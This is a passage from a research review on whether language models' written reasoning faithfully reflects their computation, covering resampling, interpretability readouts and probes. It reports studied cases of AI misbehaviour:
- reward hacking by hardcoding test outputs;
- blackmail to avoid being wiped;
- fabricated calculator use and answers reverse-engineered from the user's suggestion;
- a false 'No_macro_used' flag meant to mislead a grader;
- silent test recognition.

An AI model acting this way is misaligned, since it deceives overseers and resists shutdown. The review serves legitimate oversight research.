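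- *Completeness:* the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer A, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen only the reasoning C. I(P; A | C) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt P would remove. Suppose the reasoning leaves four options equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and a professor's hint in the prompt identifies the answer. The reasoning is then incomplete, because the prompt supplied 2 bits that it lacked. Establishing that the reasoning is necessary for the answer requires changing it and running the model again, which reading transcripts cannot replace.

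A text can meet one condition and fail another. For instance, Zaman and Srivastava replaced all of the reasoning with a single "..." and checked whether the answer changed. Reasoning that never mentions the professor can still pass this test.

Written reasoning can meet all three of Jia's conditions without mentioning the cue. In Anthropic's cancer question, the model's long argument for fish determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect, and a different argument would probably have led to a different answer. Yet a reader doesn't learn about the cue. The definitions detect an influence that bypasses the written reasoning, but not one that shapes the reasoning and goes unmentioned.

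Jia and colleagues can't calculate these quantities exactly, so they use substitutes. One compares how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. They checked the substitutes on two models that acknowledged hints in 89.4 and 54.3 percent of cases. The sensitivity measures ranked the models correctly, while another measure of necessity reversed the order. This is a weak check, because a worthless measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

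They then tried to train models to rely more on their reasoning. They did this by changing how reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, not by rewarding high scores on the measures. The change was meant to make a model less likely to learn a direct route from prompt to answer. In the version that worked best overall, only the positions in the reasoning contributed directly to the adjustment.

Jia and colleagues' smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right three-quarters of the time. After ordinary training, the model tended to follow the guess and seldom mentioned it. All four modified methods made it mention the guess much more often, and training through the reasoning positions also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong. However, the researchers counted a mention whenever the guessed number appeared in the reasoning,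 so reasoning that reached that number without referring to the guess would also count.

In the second task, the model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. Under every method, Gemma 3 4B learned to cheat by writing out a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the reasoning after ordinary training, but it appeared far more often after three of the four modified methods. A monitor could easily catch the cheating when the table is there, but the text around it can still be misleading. In one example, the table is presented as "a corrected version" of the program.

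The improvement also extended to hints that were absent from training. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics without hints, followed wrong hints about as often after the modified training as after ordinary training. It acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary training went on, but at a steady rate under the modified method. The modified training therefore made shortcuts more visible but did not stop the models from taking them.

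### Which steps change the outcome

All of these tests treat the reasoning as a whole or cut it at a few points, although a modern model may write hundreds of steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a single step by its *advantage*, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the prompt and the text so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the answer it gave in the original run. Q(s, a) is the same probability after a is added to s.

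Du and colleagues estimate these probabilities by splitting a finished response into steps at its blank lines. From the start of each step, they have the model write 50 new continuations and count how many reach the original answer. If 26 of 50 reach it when started before a step and 47 of 50 when started after it, that step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

In one competition geometry problem, the model writes at step 220 that it may have made an error in setting up the problem and should check. At step 305 it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Step 220 didn't change the probability, while step 305, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent. Du and colleagues consider the two remarks indistinguishable in importance from the text alone.

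With only 50 continuations, the standard error is about 0.07 for an estimate near one half and about 0.10 for the difference between two such estimates. Over hundreds of steps, chance would produce many apparent jumps. Du and colleagues therefore look for places where the probability moves to a new level and stays there, and they call a step consequential if it very probably moved the level by more than 0.1. On the main test problems, with thinking mode off, only 1.8 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential.

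They then asked other language models to find these steps by reading. Judges scored higher when they ranked consequential steps above the rest. Guessing scores about 0.02, and even a perfect judge could expect only about 0.6 because the labels are themselves noisy estimates. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, beat guessing but reached only a ninth to a sixth of the achievable score. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong final answers, but no more than 0.10 on responses with right ones.

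The judges were fairly small models, so a stronger one might do better, though size made little difference among the trained judges. The task was also somewhat unfair, because advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise, which isn't in the text. A mathematician could see that a step is essential to a proof without knowing whether the model would have found it anyway.

### When the outcome becomes likely

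The same data show how a model's chances develop during a response. Du and colleagues counted the responses in which the chance of a right answer was above one half at every step, including the first. With thinking mode on, the share rose from 24 to 61 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Going from the 1.7B to the 8B model, with thinking off, raised it from 25 to 39 percent. Thinking and scale therefore help mostly by making success likely from the start, and recoveries partway through contribute much less. (The analysis leaves out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about 19 percent of them. Even if none of those had counted, the share would still have been about 49 percent.)

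The probability of a correct answer at the first step includes the benefit of all the reasoning the model is about to write, so Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". A child who has mastered long division is likely to get the right quotient, but doesn't know it before working it out. To find out whether the model already has the answer, researchers would have to stop it from writing out its reasoning.

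Cues can also settle the answer early. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about who was in the wrong. At least one consequential step appeared in 58 percent of responses without the hint, but in only 15 percent with it. The model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time. In most of the hinted responses, even a sentence that mentioned the hint didn't affect the outcome, because every continuation from that prompt led to the same verdict.

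### Thought anchors

An earlier method, from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also resamples the rest of the response, but asks what would have happened if the model had written something different. For each sentence S they generate 100 continuations from the point just before it and keep those whose next sentence has a different meaning. They compare the answers that follow with those that follow S itself:

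importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The sentences that score highest on this measure, called thought anchors, mostly make a plan or go back on an earlier idea. Sentences that carry out a calculation score lower, because an earlier plan has often made the calculation inevitable.

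In one of their examples, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Early stopping misses the importance of sentence 13, because a model that has to answer right after forming a plan hasn't yet carried it out. This is a serious weakness of Lanham's first test, since it makes plans look unimportant and attributes their effect to the arithmetic.

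Thought anchors and advantage can give different results for the same sentence. Advantage measures whether a step moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. The divergence used for thought anchors has no direction, and it can rise just because probability shifted from one wrong answer to another. But advantage compares a step with whatever the model would normally have written, which may make the same point in other words. If 97 of 100 continuations make the point anyway, the step's advantage is close to zero, even if the answer would be wrong without that point. Bogdan's filter avoids this by removing those 97 continuations, but the comparison then rests on only three.

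Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 responses from one model to 10 problems, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time. They also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average.

### Steps that seem idle

If a model derives a result in two independent ways, an experimenter can spoil either derivation without changing the answer. Each derivation then seems to have played no part in the answer, although both were real reasoning. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and Bogdan and colleagues concede that their method doesn't fully handle these cases.

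Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to allow for it by testing each step twice. They slightly alter the numbers in the step, make the model answer at once, and record how much its confidence in the original answer changes. They repeat this after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps too, so that a step which could carry the answer alone gets credit for it. The score is the average size of the two changes:

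score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

They call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35 percent from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent from Nemotron3-Super-120B.

"Decorative" is a loaded word for some of these steps, because a step can be a real check even if it changes nothing. If an accountant adds up a column twice and gets the same total, the second sum was still a check, and a different total would have mattered. The score also undervalues plans, as early stopping does, because it depends on immediate answers.

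The evidence from shortening the reasoning is stronger. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of its reasoning steps. That result alone could reflect hindsight, because a finished solution is easier to shorten than to find. But they also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened texts, and it then solved as many MATH problems as before (88 percent) with 488 tokens of reasoning instead of 732. This suggests that at least a third of the original text was unnecessary. The abstract gives the reduction as 66 percent, which doesn't match those token counts.

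### Text the model would not have written

A model may react to the oddity of an edit instead of its content. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into a model's reasoning. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from another response barely changed the rate of blackmail. They also let the model continue many times from the same point and picked continuations that expressed the same idea in the model's own words. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Tests with handmade edits can therefore seriously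 underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

Models also restore ideas that have been deleted from their reasoning. Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence, let the model continue, and deleted the idea again each time it reappeared, until it stopped coming back. They call the number of rounds this took the sentence's *resilience*. Sentences that set out a plan tended to come back, so deleting them only once would have made them look unimportant.

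A different worry is that a model might recognise the tampering and deliberately change its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, told four open-weight models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked whether this had happened. The models did only slightly better than chance, and often not significantly better, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. When told there was a change and asked where, the models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time but hardly ever found a deleted or reworded one.

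This makes deliberate evasion unlikely in those models. The problem that Macar and colleagues found remains, because an edit can fail to influence the model and the model may be unable to report that. The strongest commercial models remain untested because their interfaces don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

### Dependence on a text that misleads

Even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, sentences that appear to state the motive may have little effect on it. In the blackmail scenario, models often write that their survival matters more than other ethical considerations. Macar and colleagues found that such sentences were the easiest kind to remove, taking one to four rounds, and that removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

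They take this as evidence that self-preservation doesn't drive the behaviour, but say it isn't definitive. Caution is warranted because deleting the sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, where they can still directly affect every later step. The experiment shows that the sentence has little effect, but testing the motive itself would require changing the emails.

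Macar and colleagues also found the reverse, where a hint influenced the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. They collected 40 responses in which a model followed a professor's wrong hint but never referred to it. They then copied the opening sentences of each response into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than producing a single deceptive sentence. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted responses.

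Qwen3-8B read identical résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders, and decided whether to offer an interview. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning. But the names changed how often certain remarks appeared, and across eight résumés these differences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the names' effect on the decision. For example, the remark that a candidate was overqualified strongly pushed the decision toward rejection. An applicant who read the reasoning would see remarks that affected the outcome, but not that her name had made them more likely. Someone would have to compare many responses under different names to discover that.

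### Text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest how written reasoning can be essential to an answer and still not explain it. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. Between losses there is time to read the board, think, and add one word. A person would write down whatever helps with the next ten seconds. The board wouldn't record most of the thinking, and it might contain abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else.

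On their view, written reasoning is this kind of stored state, because only the tokens carry information from one forward pass to the next. The cache is no exception, since it holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens. Such a state only has to contain what the next step needs, so it need not describe what has happened the way a log does.

Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems:

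C_n = Σ C_i · C_(n−1−i), for i from 0 to n − 1

The next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that calculates it this way needs all five earlier numbers, but listing them doesn't explain how it got 42.

In this example, an experimenter could also learn more by changing the record than by only reading it. Another formula multiplies the previous Catalan number by a simple factor, which here gives 3 × 14 = 42. A program that used this shortcut would leave the same record. To tell the two programs apart, the experimenter could change the 2 in the list to a 3. The sum would then give 47, while the shortcut would still give 42.

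The stored numbers could also be encoded. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to each number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Changing an entry would still change the result, so the test would correctly show that the program uses the record, but a reader who took the numbers literally would get every value wrong.

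Lanham's experiment provides some evidence against codes of this sort. If the model's reasoning had relied on a private code in its wording, paraphrasing should have broken it, but paraphrasing hardly mattered. However, that model hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning that reasoning models get, and a code based on which facts the model mentions, rather than how it words them, would survive a paraphrase.

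Levy and colleagues' unqualified claim that the text is not a faithful explanation of the computation is too sweeping. The partial products in a long multiplication, for example, are stored state, but they also accurately describe the main steps. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may make models more likely to store their state in words with their ordinary meanings. They doubt that this can be relied on, because the same tokens have to both continue the computation and explain it to a reader. The best text for continuing a computation may be repetitive or obscure to a person, and forcing it into clear English might remove something the model needs.

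## Studies that compare the written reasoning with internal activity

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the question or the written reasoning and inferred from the answers what happened in between. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations and compare them with the reasons the model gives. They have found some clear mismatches, but their tools are approximate too, so an apparent mismatch may come from the tool rather than the model.

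### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic developed the most detailed of these tools, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The main obstacle is that a single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so knowing that it is active explains very little. The method gets around this in four steps:

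1. *Replace.* The researchers train a substitute for the small networks that process each position in the text. It has to produce nearly the same output, but from *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million of them. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the result a replacement model.
2. *Label.* They look at the passages in which a feature is most active and name it accordingly, for example "Texas".
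3. *Trace.* For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features, and finally the output, up or down. They drop the weak links and group similar features together. What remains is the attribution graph.
4. *Suppress.* They return to the original model, force a group of features well below its normal level, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

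Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features.

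The fourth step matters most because the first three describe the substitute. Even in the fourth step, the procedure holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so certain effects have to match the graph whether or not it is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. The attribution graph for this sum shows two paths. One estimates the sum's size by combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

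The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method and it is valid, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add separately, without reference to any explanation.

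The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature adds last digits in the original model.

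Still, this case is limited evidence about written reasoning. The prompt told Claude to answer in one word, so it wrote no reasoning beforehand. Its account of carrying the 1 came in a later turn, from new forward passes. If it had written out the carrying before answering, those digits could have been real intermediate results.

The false account would mislead someone trying to predict Claude's mistakes, though it is harmless to someone who only wants to check the sum. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas an error in a rough estimate could produce either 85 or 105.

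### Working backwards from the user's answer

In two other examples, Claude writes its reasoning before the answer. To reach the final result in both, it needs the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly.

In the first example, Claude writes that it used a calculator. It had no calculator, so a log of its tool calls would be enough to disprove the claim. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing, although they concede that their method might have missed some of its work.

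In the second, the user mentions getting 4 when working the problem out by hand. The next step after the cosine is to multiply by 5. Claude writes that the cosine is 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The graph shows that the model divided the user's 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so a rough check might not catch the error. Lindsey and colleagues also found that in about half of the poems they investigated, Claude considered possible rhymes before it wrote the line leading up to them.

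For contrast, the researchers gave Claude a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64. Changing the user's suggested answer did not change this result, but in the cosine problem the written reasoning always ended at the user's suggestion.

That last comparison is an ordinary cue experiment, which anyone could run without seeing the activations. A cue experiment can establish that the user's answer influenced the model. The graph also shows at which step the answer enters and which number it determines. It doesn't show why the model relied on the user's answer, because the method copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

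### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find in the cosine problem before they looked. These limits don't make the individual findings wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often models work backwards from a user's answer.

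The replacement model is the other weak point. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that researchers accept it because its outputs match the original model's, although two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They concede that suppression experiments reduce this problem, since the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. But the features the researchers manipulate still belong to the replacement model.

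Researchers can come closer to knowing a model's hidden reason by building it in themselves. Anthropic trained a model on text about certain flaws in the programs that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 of the short chats they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat formatting. The model also tended to add an unrequested verse about its own poem, and suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of this from about 48 to about 12 percent.

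Even here, the planted reason only partly explained the model's answer. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but general cooking features contributed most to that answer. Training had apparently made suggesting chocolate a habit that no longer depended much on the planted reason.

### Turning activations into sentences

An attribution graph takes a specialist a long time to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce ordinary sentences instead. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* estimates the vector from those paragraphs alone.

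The two copies can't do this at first, so the researchers give them some examples to learn from. They cut passages of text off at random points and ask another Claude model what a language model would be thinking about there. Both copies then train on these guesses paired with the real activations. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer whenever the reconstructor gets close to the original vector, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial writing style. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

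FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average vector)

A score of 0 means the recovery is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The initial examples bring the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

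### What the readouts found in Claude

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to run code for the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

A complete log would show the problem, the tool's result and Claude's different answer, 491, but not where that answer came from. According to the readouts, the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question and went back to it instead of using the tool's result. The readouts also referred to deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, in which a feature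 for "ends in 91" was active from the question onward and outweighed the one for the tool's 492. Two quite different methods therefore give the same origin for the number, which makes this one of the best explanations so far of a single action by a frontier model. The graph gives less support to the interpretation about deception.

In a more troubling case, from the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone reading the script could see that this label was false. The readouts described it as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) notes that Anthropic later found similar signs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when the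 model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output had mentioned.

A claim about a model's motive is hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one on a toy problem in which a user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the readout so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers conclude that the readout had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result shows only that some state connected with the reward affects the choice, and that this state could equally be a representation of the instructions.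 Šekrst and Geld's reading is safer, especially as the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't appear when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

Readouts also suggest that models often recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. These rates depend on an arbitrary rule that counts a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens has a readout that refers to testing. In the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the readouts showed this suspicion less often than the text did.

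Anthropic also gave the tool to automated auditors investigating a model with the planted goal of exploiting scoring flaws. Without access to the training data, the auditors found the underlying motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools alone.

### Why a fluent readout can be wrong

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that recovering a vector only requires a description that identifies it. "The man in the green hat" may be enough to find someone in a crowd, but it doesn't explain what he is doing there. It also works if the hat is blue, as long as the listener knows that the speaker mixes up the two colours. Similarly, a reconstructor can learn to get the right vector from a false description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score is still the main criterion users of these tools apply.

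*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders trained on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the normal one had a reconstruction score of 0.70 and the false one 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the false one's claims were implausible. The normal one was also unreliable, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning while its reconstruction score rose.

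This is probably because most of the useful information is in the last paragraph, which usually quotes the word where the text stops. Claude tended to quote that word correctly even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained on last paragraphs alone still scored 0.67.

This was a small, fairly old model with limited training data, and Anthropic's readouts for Opus 4.6 are considerably better. They are right 64 percent of the time about the theme of a text, but only 28 percent of the time about names and 24 percent about details. Opus 4.6 also has a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to whether readouts are true, even when comparing autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, since recurring claims are more often true.

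Researchers could measure the tool's accuracy only on claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text itself. There is nothing to check claims about the model's thinking against, so nobody knows whether a tool that is wrong about a third of the themes on the page is more or less accurate about the model's thoughts.

Better training may help a little. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reward so that a description has to fit a range of possible activations, which slowed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing had another model penalise false claims directly. Doing this throughout training mostly made the readouts vaguer, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Doing it briefly at the end made the claims more accurate with much less added vagueness.

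### What a readout misses about influence

Even an accurate readout shows only what a model represents at one moment, but someone who asks why the model gave an answer usually wants to know what the answer depended on.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether internal evidence helps explain a model's behaviour. They first built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the parameters to a and b, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled the model.

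They made a test from thousands of such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a set of labelled features, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two models it studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and a night of automated attempts to find better instructions for using the tools didn't change it.

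The readouts usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases.

Bazzani and Mossing got a compatible result with planted cues. In their test, Qwen3-8B received 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it answered that question wrongly, a judge decided from the readout whether the square had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

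The readouts were better at showing what the model was doing at the time. In a set of office tasks, a broken tool prevented Qwen from finding a fact, and it sometimes invented one without admitting it. Readouts from the invented passage sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", while the false alarm rate on honest transcripts was only about 1 percent. So the readouts may help detect when a model is making something up, even if they can't identify which part of the prompt led it to do so.

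Karvonen's result has limits. The autoencoders were for fairly small open models, and the readers weren't allowed to alter the activations, although such tests are the main reason to trust attribution graphs. The same kinds of tools had also helped auditors find planted goals, perhaps because heavy training on one odd goal leaves an unusually strong trace. For ordinary behaviour, though, editing the prompt and rerunning the model looks like the better method, and a complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

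Activation oracles also have problems. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether an oracle could use the tokens just before a response to predict which of two answers would follow. The oracle scored 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

Researchers can also use activations just to flag reasoning that may be unfaithful, without explaining how the model actually reached its answer. They often use a probe, a small classifier that reads one fact from the activations. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that probes can sometimes read a model's answer from its activations while the model is still writing out its reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how the activations change across layers and over the course of the reasoning.

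They start with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words that it inclines the model to write. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change there would affect the last layer L, at the same position and all later ones:

J_ℓ = average over positions t of Σ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), summed over t′ ≥ t

Here h is the activation vector at a given layer and position. Multiplying h by J_ℓ converts it into the last layer's representation, and the model's usual final step then scores every token.

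Wang and colleagues divide each piece of reasoning into five equal parts. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful example, they subtract the average activations of one from the other at every layer and in every part, and keep the words that best match the difference. For a new text, they record which of these words are strong, where they are strong, and how the pattern changes across layers and parts. A simple classifier then predicts whether the text is faithful.

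The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show the results with activations from two models.

| Dataset | Texts | Unfaithful (%) | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (questions with misleading hints) | 1,016 | 88 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | 23 | 0.765 | 0.720 |
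| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | 32 | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 389 | 28 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| HLE-Bio (difficult biomedical questions) | 161 | 40 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | | | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. Language models that judged the text by reading it did even worse, but they had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and a frontier model might well do better.

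On BonaFide, faithful reasoning matched words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" more strongly than unfaithful reasoning did, and the match peaked in deeper layers. On AQuA, faithful and unfaithful reasoning looked the same in the later layers for the first 30 percent of the text and differed most at the end. Wang and colleagues infer that faithful reasoning stays tied to the question and includes more checking, while unfaithful reasoning shifts early to explaining and reporting.

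This work probably doesn't measure the gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation, because most of the activations come from models that didn't write the text. Ten models wrote the BonaFide texts, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the others. Wang and colleagues fed the finished texts to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded those two models' activations. Except when Llama processed text it had generated, the classifier had no access to the computation behind the answer. Otherwise, it detects unfaithful reasoning from how another model processes the text, so it relies on information in the text itself.

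The labels have a similar weakness. In BonaFide, every answer followed the misleading hint, and a text is labeled faithful if it acknowledges the hint, which a careful reader could see. In the other four datasets, experts labeled the texts by reading them. The experts agreed well with one another, but their labels could still be wrong if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

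The accuracy would also be too low for many practical purposes. If 100 of 1,000 texts were unfaithful and the classifier judged 75 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 75 of the unfaithful texts and 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false.

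## Experiments that forecast a result before it is produced

A model computes many activations as it processes a prompt, before it writes anything. Researchers can record those activations and try to predict the answer itself (the model will choose B), a property of the answer (it will be wrong, or it will be a refusal), or the reason for it (the model will choose B because it represents the date in option A as impossible). Researchers have predicted answers and their properties many times, often with modest accuracy, but they have hardly ever predicted the reason for an answer.

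### Training and testing a probe

The usual tool is a probe. To build one that forecasts errors in mathematics, a researcher runs a model on several thousand problems, saves the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, and marks each answer right or wrong. The simplest kind of probe turns the vector into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If w·h + b is 1.2, the formula gives a 77 percent chance of success. Training adjusts w and b to fit the recorded outcomes and leaves the language model unchanged.

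A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of outcomes perfectly even if the activations are unrelated to the outcomes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 8,192 activations per prompt and only 100 prompts, so it penalised large weights and scored the probe only on prompts outside its training set. It also repeated the whole procedure on 200 random shuffles of the outcomes to measure what the probe would score by chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that a researcher who tries many layers and reports the one that does best on the test data will overstate the accuracy.

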